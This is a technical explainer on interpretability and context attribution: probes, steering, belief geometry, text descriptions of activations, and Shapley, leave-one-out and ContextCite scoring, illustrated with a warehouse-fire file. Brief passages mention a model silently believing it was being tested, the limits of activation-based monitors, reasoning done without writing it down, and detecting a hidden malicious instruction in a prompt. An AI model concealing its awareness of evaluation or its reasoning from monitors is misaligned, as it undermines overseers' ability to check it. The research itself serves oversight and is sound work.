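Karim and colleagues' key-and-word experiments are the best-known example of evidence that a model registers but doesn't use. They divide the model's errors into two kinds. In some, the model gives no answer, because its most likely next token isn't one of about 50 candidate words. In others, that token is a candidate, but the wrong one. Their main results come from tests with filler text that repeats the wrong word twelve times.

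| Model | Filler between evidence and question | Accuracy | Errors with no answer | Errors with the wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 256 tokens, repeating the wrong word | 10.7% | 35% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 512 tokens, repeating the wrong word | 0.3% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 512 tokens, one unrelated token repeated | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,048 tokens, repeating the wrong word | 38.5% | 2% | 98% |

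Karim and colleagues conclude that wrong words account for most errors in hard cases, but the third row shows that this depends on the filler. Without the repeated wrong word, Qwen nearly always failed by not answering.

Their probe found the right word in 74% of wrong-word errors with 256 tokens of filler and 39% with 512. In a second task, which assigns three words in turn to one key and asks for the first, the probe found the right word in 35% of errors at 256 tokens and 12% at 512.

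All of these figures are well above the 2% expected from guessing among 50 candidates, but that baseline is too low. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) uses a stricter one that counts only the values present in the prompt. A probe that identified the assigned words and picked one at random would be right half the time with two words and a third of the time with three. Only the 74% result is clearly better than that. Even there, the probe may not have recovered which word belonged to which key. The wrong word appeared many more times than the right one, so the probe could have succeeded by picking the rarer word.

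Karim and colleagues also restated the correct key and word every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on the two-key task from 0 to 399 out of 400. The model can evidently do the task when the evidence is nearby. But restating the evidence supplies it again, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had registered the original. The paper reports no probe results at that distance. They also designed controls with irrelevant or wrong restatements, but they report results only for restatements with the right word. For Llama-3.2-3B with 2,048 tokens of filler, restating the first of three words left accuracy near zero because the model had stopped naming candidate words.

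### Measuring available and used information

Karim and colleagues estimate available information (in the hidden state) and used information (in the chosen answer) from error rates, with a standard result called Fano's inequality. With *M* equally likely candidates and an error rate of ε, the information is at least

log₂ M − h(ε) − ε log₂(M − 1)

where h(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. Identifying one of 50 words takes 5.64 bits. At 256 tokens, the model's highest-scoring candidate was right 25.5% of the time, which gives at least 0.64 bits of used information. The same formula gives 3.35 bits for a probe that is right 74% of the time.

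The difference between the two figures doesn't measure unused information. The first figure covers all trials and the second covers only errors, so Karim and colleagues treat the second as a rough guide. The 0.64 bits is also a minimum, and the model's answers may carry more information. For example, if a model always answered with the word that follows the right one on the list, its accuracy would be zero, but anyone who knew this pattern could work out the right word from its answer every time.

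### A wrong answer from informative scores

A model scores every candidate word before choosing one. Ravulapalli and Chadha show with a small counterexample that a probe can be more accurate than the model's answer even if no information has been lost by the time the model computes these scores. Let the right answer *Z* be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the hidden state equal *Z*. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of *Z* − 2, then chooses the answer with the higher score. Since *Z* − 2 is always negative, the model always answers 0 and is right half the time, while a probe can recover *Z* exactly from either the hidden state or the scores.

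| Right answer | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's answer | Probability it gives to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 27% |

The model always answers 0, so it is wrong whenever the right answer is 1. A probe on the hidden state gives the right answer on all of these errors, but so does the second score, which is −2 for one right answer and −1 for the other. The model loses this information only when it picks the answer with the highest score.

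The model's answer never changes, but its probability for 1 rises from 12% to 27%, an update of 4.3 decibans. An investigator who recorded only answers would therefore conclude that the model ignored the evidence, while one who recorded token probabilities would see an update in the right direction.

Researchers can test whether information is lost before it reaches the scores by training one decoder on the hidden state and another on the scores, then comparing them on the same errors. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this on Pythia-1.4B, a small model whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. Each prompt matched six names to tasks and asked for one of them. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, the hidden-state decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the score decoder 18.1%, so they detected no advantage for the hidden state.

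This is a weak test because picking one of the prompt's six tasks at random would succeed 16.7% of the time. Both decoders had only about 20 training examples per task, and the test used new wording. Information may still be lost before the scores are computed, but the gap between a probe and the model's answer doesn't show that it is.

In another experiment, six models tracked the value of a variable through a short computer program. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one six to nine times as often as the stricter baseline predicts. But the probe never did better than the model's own scores, and the right value was the model's second choice in 29–41% of cases. An investigator with access to token probabilities could have recovered much of this information without a probe.

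Probes can also recover outdated facts. In a task where objects move between boxes, Ravulapalli and Chadha's probes identified the original contents 54–87% of the time and the current contents at most 29%. If a report in the warehouse file corrects an earlier one, recovering the original claim with a probe doesn't show that the model registered the correction.

### Steering toward what the probe reads

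Researchers can also test a probe by pushing the hidden state toward the probe's answer and checking whether the model's answer changes. When Ravulapalli and Chadha did this to the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, they corrected 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a push of the same size in a random direction. The later layers can therefore turn a push toward the probe's answer into the right output.

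However, pushing the model toward an answer may give it one it didn't have. About 5% of the way through training, pushing toward the known right answer corrected 239 of 298 errors, while pushing toward the probe's answer corrected only 56. Success with the known answer is weak evidence of what the model had registered, because the researchers supplied that answer.

A probe also becomes less accurate when the model changes. During further training on coding tasks, the accuracy of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 86% to 71%, while probes refitted at each stage fell only to 79%. Some of the original probe's drop therefore came from a mismatch with the new hidden states rather than a loss of information. A probe used as a monitor has to be checked again after each model update.

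### Smoking that prevents lung cancer

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested models on 80 questions about cause and effect in which the evidence in the prompt contradicted what the models had learned in training. One question was set in an invented world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe only on questions where the evidence agreed with common sense, then applied it unchanged to the contradictory ones. Across eight models, the probe recovered the answer the evidence supported at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35.0–52.5% of the time.

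Ding and Zhang paired each question with one that swapped cause and effect, so a good probe had to give opposite answers to the two. They chose the layer using only the commonsense questions. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 30–36 percentage points lower.

When the direction the probe found was removed from a late layer of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the difference between the model's outputs on the two questions in a pair fell by 96%. Removing a direction fitted to nonsense questions reduced it by 32%, and removing a random direction had no detectable effect. So the model uses the probe's direction for something, but pushing the hidden state along it changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Copying in the whole hidden state from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 errors, though this also copies whatever answer the model had prepared for the other question.

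The gap between 97% and 50% probably overstates how well the models registered the evidence. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the right answer was partly tied to the form of the question, so the probe may have recognised the form. They then built stricter questions that separate a direct cause from a shared cause or a mere correlation. A probe on Qwen2.5-14B answered all of these correctly, but so did the model itself, so there was no gap. Probes trained on one wording averaged only 67% accuracy on another.

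The answer format also made a large difference. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.3% when it had to say yes or no and 98.8% when it chose between two arrows labelled A and B. The evidence affected the model's answers in one format but not the other, so calling it unused is too strong. An investigator can discover this by asking the question differently, without access to the hidden states.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

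The probes above test for a single word or answer, but a belief can also be a set of probabilities. Researchers study such beliefs with hidden Markov models, random processes in which a hidden condition changes over time and affects what an observer sees.

In an invented example, a machine is either sound or faulty, and each minute it has a 90% chance of staying in the same condition. An alarm sounds in 80% of minutes when the machine is faulty and 20% when it is sound. An observer who starts out 50% confident that the machine is faulty should be 80% confident after hearing an alarm. Before the next minute's evidence, that confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, because the machine may have changed condition. If no alarm then sounds, it should fall to about 42%.

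With three possible conditions instead of two, every belief is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one condition, and the centre represents complete uncertainty. If a linear map turns a model's hidden states into the right points in the triangle, those states have the geometry of the ideal observer's beliefs. Shai and colleagues found this in 2024 in models trained on such processes. According to *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Balcells and colleagues (2026) found that open language models build the same geometry from a sequence in the prompt and use it. They also found that models keep distinctions that affect only later tokens, which the next-token prediction alone would not reveal.

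In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a belief in the model's hidden state affects its predictions. They gave Qwen-3-1.7B a long sequence of symbols, then replaced its hidden state at the last position with the one from a different sequence. If the model uses the belief in that state, its prediction should move toward the one the other sequence supports.

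Replacing the whole state worked in the later layers. In the first three layers, it failed when the task required combining evidence over a long stretch, even though a probe could already read the belief there. The replacement probably failed because later layers can gather the information again from the earlier tokens, which the researchers didn't change. In OLMo-2-1B, another small open model, the belief was also readable, but the replacement failed at every layer.

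Replacing OLMo's whole last-layer state gives the model's own prediction for the other sequence. Dai and colleagues count the replacement as a success only if that prediction matches the ideal observer's, so the failure means that OLMo's predictions didn't follow the ideal belief in the first place. The result still shows that a belief can be readable from the hidden state without being used in the prediction. It doesn't show that OLMo had computed the belief, because the probe might have done most of the calculation from a state that merely contained the recent symbols. In Qwen, a large enough probe could read the belief almost perfectly from near the start of the network. Simple statistics about pairs of neighbouring symbols were also easy to read, but replacing them had almost no effect when the task required a longer memory.

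Comparing several models can help show whether a probe's success reflects what a model learned. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on ordinary-looking documents with a hidden variable that takes eight values. The trained model's hidden states contained a noisy version of the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to those values. A control model that hadn't learned the planted pattern still guessed the current value better than chance, but its hidden states matched the full set of probabilities poorly. A probe that only identifies the most likely value would therefore have given the trained model too much credit.

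A single direction may also be too simple to describe a belief. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies models that infer the average and spread of a set of numbers, and finds that their beliefs lie on curved surfaces. Moving in a straight line to change one quantity can also change the other. Steering along the curve causes fewer of these side effects.

In a realistic flight-recommendation task, Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to read the model's beliefs about a user, both before and after the latest evidence, from roughly the middle layers on. Here too, they say, the probes alone can't show whether those beliefs affect the model's recommendations.

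### Training can leave information readable but unused

Li, Zheng and colleagues offer the clearest demonstration that a model can keep information and stop acting on it. They trained small transformers to predict sequences that depended on two hidden variables. Then they trained the models further on a task that rewarded only one of the variables and measured what happened to the other in three ways:

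- whether a probe could still recover it
- whether it still affected the model's decision
- how much of the variation in the hidden states it accounted for.

The second measure compared the model's decisions on two sequences that differed only in the evidence about the unrewarded variable. Like altering a report in the warehouse file, this tests whether the model uses the evidence, so it doesn't depend on a probe.

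| What happened to the information | Recoverable? | Affects the decision? | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | No | No | Little or none |
| Rerouted | Yes | No | May change |
| Rescaled | Yes | Yes | Smaller |

When the models learned by copying examples, the part of the information that helps predict the next token remained 98% as recoverable as before, but the unrewarded variable's effect on their decisions fell to 15% of its original level. A second group learned from rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. These models earned the same reward, but the variable kept its full effect on their decisions. Task performance therefore doesn't show whether the variable still affects a model's decisions.

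Training nearly erased information only under an extreme setting that kept shrinking the model's weights over 50,000 steps, and only where neither the reward nor the next token depended on that information. In other runs, the information's share of the variation fell up to a thousandfold, but a probe could still recover most of the information. A small signal can still matter, because if one layer halves a number and the next layer doubles its weight on that number, the output stays the same.

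These models had only a few layers and learned from artificial sequences. Li, Zheng and colleagues found a similar separation in open language models, which makes it more plausible that a report could stay readable in a model's hidden state after training has taught the model to answer without using the report.

Removing the direction that a probe uses is a less reliable test. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) examined a small puzzle solver that isn't a language model. Probes recovered facts such as broken Sudoku rules with about 90% accuracy, but removing the probes' directions hurt performance no more than removing random ones. Blanking out the solver's entire main state lowered its accuracy on Sudoku cells by 19 points. The solver may not use those facts, or it may store them in several places, so removing one copy has little effect.

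### Four conditions for an internal belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* sets four conditions for calling an internal state a belief:

- accuracy: the state generally matches the truth where the model should know it
- coherence: related beliefs fit together
- uniformity: the same method of reading the state works across subjects
- use: the model relies on the state, in the way a belief should work, to decide what to output.

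Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four with probes on hidden states and individual attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was moderate. Training the probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects, whereas the earlier paper had found weak evidence against uniformity. The choice of training data may explain some of the difference.

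The evidence for use is the least convincing of the four. As with the corrected Pythia errors, steering shows that a model responds when someone changes its state, but the condition is about how the model uses that state without intervention. These tests also concern whether statements are true in general. A model could represent the truth of "Paris is in France" very well and still fail to register a neighbour's recollection in the middle of a forty-page file.

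### Translating hidden states into text

Investigators must decide in advance what a probe should test for. Newer tools instead describe a hidden state in words, so they can reveal something nobody thought to check. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues copied hidden states into a prompt that made the model describe them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a model, one to describe a hidden state in words and the other to rebuild the state from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for making the rebuilt state close to the original. A description that leaves out important content should make the state harder to rebuild.

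Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods, which matters because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. The copy that writes them is itself a language model, so it may add plausible details that aren't in the hidden state.

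Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads words from the middle layers. It estimates how small changes in a hidden state would affect the model's later output, averaged over many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards groups of examples that give poor readings. This version finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, although they present the work as preliminary.

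Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable, but fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been difficult. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but its team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. These tools are becoming more important because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

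For the warehouse file, a description that mentions a power cut would be a useful lead. The investigator could then change the neighbour's "off" to "on" and run the tool again. If the new description still mentions a power cut, that mention probably came from something other than report B.

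## Attribution by removing or altering the evidence

Even if a probe can recover the power cut from a model's hidden states, the power cut may have no effect on the answer. The direct way to find out is to take report B out of the file and ask again. Suppose an investigator does this with every combination of the warehouse reports and finds that report C, on the floor area and the roof, never makes a difference. The other two reports then give four results:

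| Reports in the prompt | Belief in an electrical fault | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | +6.0 dB |
| A only | 0.80 | +6.0 dB |
| B only | 0.33 | −3.0 dB |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0 dB |

An attribution is a score for how much an input contributed to an output. The simplest kind is leave-one-out, which removes one report from the full file and records the change in belief. Removing A lowers the belief by 9.0 dB, so A scores +9.0, while removing B changes nothing, so B scores zero.

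B's score of zero is misleading, because B lowers the belief by 3.0 dB when A is absent, as it should. The model can therefore treat the neighbour's recollection as evidence against an electrical fault, but it stops doing so when the inspector's report is in the same file. The two scores also add up to 9.0 dB, although the reports together moved the belief by only 6.0 dB.

### Shapley values

A fairer division comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members. The investigator adds the reports one at a time, notes how far each moves the belief when it arrives, and averages over every possible order. If A comes first, it adds 6.0 dB and B then adds nothing. If B comes first, it takes away 3.0 dB and A then adds 9.0. The Shapley values are therefore

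A: (6.0 + 9.0) / 2 = +7.5 dB

B: (0 − 3.0) / 2 = −1.5 dB

and C gets zero. The total is +6.0 dB, the whole change in belief. For *n* reports, with v(S) as the belief in log-odds when the prompt contains the set of reports S, the value of report *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out *i*. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) explains the appeal of this rule. It distributes the whole total, treats documents equally if they contribute equally to every group, gives nothing to a document that never changes anything, and adds up properly across questions. No other rule does all four.

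The two methods differ most when reports overlap or depend on each other. In the table below, the second case assumes that the model gains nothing from a repeat of report A. In the third case, one report gives the serial number of a faulty fuse box and another gives the building that fuse box was in.

| Case | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignores B when A is present | A +9.0, B 0 | A +7.5, B −1.5 |
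| Two copies of A, worth 6.0 dB together | 0 and 0 | +3.0 and +3.0 |
| Two reports worth 6.0 dB together and nothing alone | +6.0 and +6.0 | +3.0 and +3.0 |

Leave-one-out would give both copies of A a score of zero, although the model's whole update came from them. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a milder example from a team of three AI agents. The agents' Shapley values were 3, 11 and 0, but their leave-one-out scores were 0, 8 and 0, even though no agent duplicated another. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) also reports that leave-one-out fails when documents repeat each other.

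Shapley values lose information too. A model that always counted A as +7.5 dB and B as −1.5 dB would get the same values as the model in the warehouse case without ignoring either. The additivity test distinguishes the two. In the warehouse case, the joint update is 6.0 dB and the separate updates add up to 3.0 dB, so the interaction is +3.0 dB, while for the other model it would be zero. With only a few reports, it's better to publish the whole table of results than any single set of scores.

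Testing every combination becomes impractical for longer files, because *n* pieces of text have 2ⁿ combinations. Three reports need 8 prompts, but forty pages would need about a trillion. *TracLLM* (2025) describes the usual approximation, which adds the texts one at a time in randomly sampled orders. A hundred random orders of forty pages still take about 4,000 model calls. *Fair Document Valuation* describes another shortcut, which is to group similar documents.

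*MaxShapley* (2025) reduces model calls differently. A language model splits the answer into key points and judges how well each source supports each point. A group of sources is scored on each point by its best-supporting source alone, which makes the Shapley values easy to calculate. With *m* sources and *n* key points, this takes *m* × *n* judgments, or fewer requests if they are batched. But the method never reruns the original model with a source removed, so it identifies the sources that support an answer, which may not be the ones that produced it.

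*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls these corroborative and contributive attribution. If a model misreads report C and concludes that the roof caught fire first, no report supports the conclusion, but report C caused it.

### What to put in the gap

"Removing" a report can mean several things, and each of them changes more than the evidence.

| Operation on report B | What it keeps | What else it changes |
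|---|---|---|
| Delete it | The wording of everything else | Length, positions, and references such as "the second report" |
| Replace its content with "REDACTED" | The layout and headings | Tells the model that someone withheld something |
| Replace it with neutral text of the same length | Length and positions | Adds new content, which may not be neutral |
| Reverse it, so that the power was on | Length, style, source and topic | Replaces the evidence with opposite evidence |

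Deletion can change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence changes "he" from Charlie to John. Deleting single words or phrases is riskier still, because it often breaks the grammar and makes the model's output erratic, according to *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025). The method in that paper instead replaces them with bland substitutes, which another model writes to fit the sentence.

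In their key-and-word experiments, Karim and colleagues replace the assigned word with "REDACTED" and keep the key, the brackets, the question and the competing words, so that the distance between the evidence and the question stays about the same. They acknowledge that this isn't neutral. The label usually makes a model less likely to commit to an answer, which lowers the probability it gives to the right answer without the evidence. This errs on the safe side for their purpose, which is to flag answers that may lack support, but it biases measurements of influence because the evidence seems to have raised the probability by more than it did.

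Karim and colleagues suggest using several operations (deletion, redaction and a mask of the same length) and reporting the lowest and highest results. If report B's effect when A is absent is −3.0 dB with deletion, −2.8 dB with neutral text and −0.5 dB with redaction, the investigator can say that B lowers the belief, but not by how much. The redaction result may differ because the model treats a redacted witness statement as suspicious in itself.

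Reversal measures the gap between two opposite pieces of evidence, so it should affect a good reasoner more than removal does. It's also the best check that the model responds to what the neighbour recalls and not just to the presence of a neighbour, since almost nothing else in the prompt changes.

### Attribution with fewer calls

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, ContextCite, estimates the influence of every sentence from a fixed number of model calls:

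1. Split the text into sentences, and keep the response that the model has already written.
2. Make 32 or more copies of the text, keeping each sentence in each copy with a probability of one half.
3. For each copy, find the probability that the model would write the same response, and convert it to log-odds.
4. Fit a straight-line formula, log-odds ≈ b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 if the copy contains sentence *i* and 0 if it doesn't.

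The weights *w* are the scores. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most of them to zero, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of calls needed therefore grows mainly with the number of sentences that matter and only slowly with the length of the text. In one example, 32 calls were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

In another example, the question was which artist worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. Llama-3-70B answered Steven Wilson, and ContextCite gave a score of 7.96 to a sentence about the 2011 album and 5.17 to one about Wilson's work with other bands, so it found both pieces of evidence. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the text, the instruction got the highest score more than 95% of the time. Such an instruction is easier to identify than a report that moves a belief by 3 dB, because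 it controls the whole response.

For the belief in the warehouse case, the formula gives the same weights as Shapley, +7.5 and −1.5 dB, if we ignore LASSO's shrinkage. But its predictions are 0.75 dB off for every combination, because a sum can't represent the interaction between A and B. Repetition is a bigger problem. With five copies of A, a given copy changes the belief only if the other four are missing, which happens in one random selection out of sixteen. Its weight is therefore 6.0/16, or about 0.4 dB, where Shapley would give 1.2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the formula to fail on such texts, and recommend testing its predictions on combinations it wasn't fitted to.

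Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, go back to removing one sentence at a time but measure the change differently. Their method, ARC-JSD, compares the model's full set of next-token probabilities with and without the sentence, at every token of the response. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For distributions P and Q with average M, it is

JSD = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

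where KL(P, M) = Σ P log₂(P/M). It runs from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with nothing in common. ARC-JSD picked out the labelled sentence more accurately than earlier methods, by about 10.7% on average, with four small models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

The divergence has no sign, so a report that raises a belief and one that lowers it can get the same score. The divergence is also small when the update is modest. Suppose a model perfectly weighs report B, which is worth 3 dB, so that removing it raises the model's belief from 0.67 to 0.80. For a single yes-or-no token, the divergence is 0.017 bits. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest treating an answer as resting on no evidence in the prompt if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, which they estimate is about the noise level. B would fall below that threshold even though the model weighed it perfectly.

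*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids rerunning the model. It stores the hidden state that precedes each token of the text. For each token of the response, it finds the stored states most similar to the model's state when it wrote that token, then predicts the next token by a vote among the tokens that followed those states. It then calculates exact Shapley values for the vote. With Llama-3, this method found the right passage for 92.5% of the marked keywords in one dataset, compared with 83.9% for a simpler comparison of hidden states.

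TokenShapley's values are exact for the vote, not for the model's own output. A token can only get credit if it also appears in the response, so the method suits copied names and dates much better than beliefs. If the model answers "80%" and no report contains that figure, TokenShapley can't credit any report for it.

| Method | Model calls for *n* pieces of text | Calls for 94 sentences |
|---|---|---|
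| Leave-one-out, ARC-JSD | n + 1 | 95 |
| Exact Shapley | 2ⁿ | About 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Shapley from 100 random orders | About 100n | 9,400 |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | 32 to 256 |
| TokenShapley | No reruns, one pass to store the text | None |

Li, Chen and colleagues report that ARC-JSD is up to three times faster than earlier methods, but their formula for ContextCite's computation leaves out the length of the text, even though each call reads about half of it. In their longest dataset, texts average 94 sentences. Judging by the number of calls, ContextCite needs less computation than ARC-JSD on this dataset when it uses 32 copies, but more when it uses 256.

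Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that leave-one-out scores don't have to cost more for longer texts. Their method turns each token down slightly instead of removing it, by partly masking the attention it receives, and works out from the model's gradients what full removal would do. To get every score to within an error of ε, it needs on the order of

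√log(1/ε) / ε

evaluations, however many tokens there are, and no method of this type can do fundamentally better. The guarantee holds only if the output responds smoothly to this partial masking. Liaw and colleagues found signs of that in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. The method needs access to the model's internals, and its scores are still leave-one-out scores, so two copies of report A would still get zero each.

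### How to score an attribution

Researchers usually judge these methods by two measures, both of which Cohen-Wang and colleagues use. The top-k log-probability drop removes the *k* pieces of text with the highest scores and measures how much less likely the original response becomes:

drop = log P(response, given the full text) − log P(response, given the text without the top k)

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well the scores given to pieces of the text predict the probability of the response when only some pieces remain. It is the rank correlation, across many random selections of the text, between the sum of the remaining pieces' scores and the actual probability of the response. An LDS of 1 means that the sums rank the selections in the same order as the probabilities.

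Neither measure would reveal the problem with report B. Leave-one-out and Shapley both put A at the top, so their top-1 drops are identical. If we compute the LDS for the belief over every combination of reports, leave-one-out scores 0.94 and Shapley 0.95, although only Shapley gives B any influence. A high score on either measure therefore doesn't show that a method has found the counter-evidence.

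### When the model already knew the answer

If a model learned a fact in training, removing a document that states it may not change the model's answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a programming manual that says a certain command works in an old version of a software library. The manual supports the model's answer, but it gets an attribution score close to zero, as an irrelevant page would, because the model would have given the same answer without it.

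To study this, they trained copies of three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then asked questions accompanied by six passages, three from those texts and three from texts that the models hadn't trained on, and applied four attribution methods before and after the training. They propose four measures of their own:

- A task score for the highest-ranked passages, based on correct answers instead of the probability of a response. It combines how much of the benefit of the full text those passages provide alone with how much of it disappears without them.
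- The agreement between a method's rankings before and after the training, where 1 means identical rankings.
- An average of the task score and the agreement.
- The share of passages for which the method's scores correctly show whether the model had trained on them.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. The drop and the LDS come from HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, and the other columns come from the cybersecurity questions. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out with less compute.

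| Method | Top-1 drop | LDS | Task score, top passage | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 41.7 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| AttriBoT | 23.3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| TracLLM | 22.3 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| TokenShapley | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.43 |

ContextCite scores best on the two removal measures, and TracLLM does best on the task score. Trinh and colleagues point out that the removal measures favour methods that work by removal, such as ContextCite, which fits its scores to the same kind of data that the LDS tests. Exact leave-one-out finds the single piece of text whose removal causes the largest drop, so nothing can beat it at k = 1. ContextCite's large lead over AttriBoT in the first column must therefore come from AttriBoT's approximations or from differences in how the researchers ran the two methods.

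The parts of the task score can be more informative than the total. With Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top three passages alone provided the full benefit of the text, but removing them took away only 44% of that benefit. The passages were sufficient but not necessary, so the remaining ones must have contained much of the same information. The evidence was redundant, as in the case of the two copies, but this time the measure detects the redundancy.

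Across all models and methods, the agreement between rankings before and after training was only 0.34–0.56. Even these scores overstate the agreement, because two random orderings of six passages would average slightly over 0.3. All of the methods failed to identify which passages the model had trained on. The best was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods fail when a model already has the knowledge. The low agreement doesn't quite show this, because a model that has learned a fact depends less on the passage that states it, and a method that measures dependence should then give that passage a lower score. Training can also change a model in other ways, so a copy trained on unrelated texts would be a useful comparison. The practical warning still holds, since a low score can mean either that a passage was irrelevant or that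 the model didn't need it.

Asking the question with no documents, or with invented names in place of the real ones, can often show whether the model's prior knowledge was hiding a report's influence. It probably was if the report's score rises sharply with the invented names.

### Influence that passes through the model's own reasoning

Evidence can also reach the answer through text the model wrote. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a response that says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If someone removes the birth date from the document but leaves the response unchanged, the model can still work out the age from its own first sentence. ContextCite may then find no source for the age, although it came from the document.

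Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this by also scoring how much each part of the response depends on the parts before it. Their method, CAGE, sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1. It then follows every path from the answer back to the prompt. If the matrix *A* holds the direct influences, the total influence is

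Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where *I* is the identity matrix. Suppose the model writes one sentence of reasoning, which depends 90% on report A and 10% on report B. Its answer depends 70% on that sentence, 10% directly on A and 20% directly on B. Looking only at direct influence, B seems twice as important as A. Adding the path through the reasoning gives

A: 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.73

B: 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.27

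Walker and Ewetz tested this on school maths problems with irrelevant sentences added. They counted a necessary sentence as covered if its share of the total influence was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. With Qwen 3 4B and simple removal as the underlying method, CAGE raised coverage from 19% to 44%. It improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average, but in many comparisons it still left more than half of the necessary sentences uncovered.

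CAGE has a serious drawback for work on beliefs. Removing counter-evidence makes the model's conclusion more likely, so that evidence gets a negative score, and CAGE sets negative scores to zero. A report that made the conclusion less likely would therefore disappear from the graph. Walker and Ewetz zero these scores because they can cancel out or grow out of control as they pass along the paths, and their tests show that keeping them makes the results worse. They suggest signed graphs as future work.

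*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the steps in a particular piece of reasoning affect later ones, using a number of model calls proportional to the number of steps. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) mentions FlashTrace, a method by Pan and colleagues that traces influence from the response back through the reasoning to the source text.

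An investigator who can edit the reasoning doesn't need a graph to separate the two routes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) does this for hints about the answer to a question, using a standard technique called causal mediation analysis. For report A, the steps would be:

1. Have the model reason and answer without A. This is the baseline.
2. Add A to the prompt but keep the reasoning from step 1. The change from the baseline is the direct effect.
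3. Take A out again and insert reasoning that the model wrote with A in the prompt. The change from the baseline is the effect through the reasoning.

The two effects needn't add up to the total, for the same reason that the effects of A and B don't. The third step also produces a prompt in which the model's reasoning cites an inspection that isn't in the file. If the model detects the mismatch, it may rely less on that reasoning, and the measured indirect effect would then be too small.

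### Explaining a change of belief

Most of these methods explain a response the model has already written. They measure how removing or altering evidence changes the probability of the same words, which can be very different from how it changes the model's belief. Suppose the model's response is "The neighbour says the power was off, but the melted wiring points to an electrical fault. I'd put it at 80%." If the investigator removes the neighbour's report, B, the model becomes much less likely to write the first sentence, so B gets a high score even though the model's estimate stays at 80%.

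To explain the change of belief, the investigator should let the model write a new answer for each version of the file:

1. Fix the claim, the question and the readout, and decide what the file looks like with no evidence in it.
2. Divide the evidence into pieces that make sense separately. Keep a statement together with its source and with any later correction.
3. Build a prompt for every combination of pieces, in the same order each time. If there are more than about eight pieces, use a random sample of orders instead.
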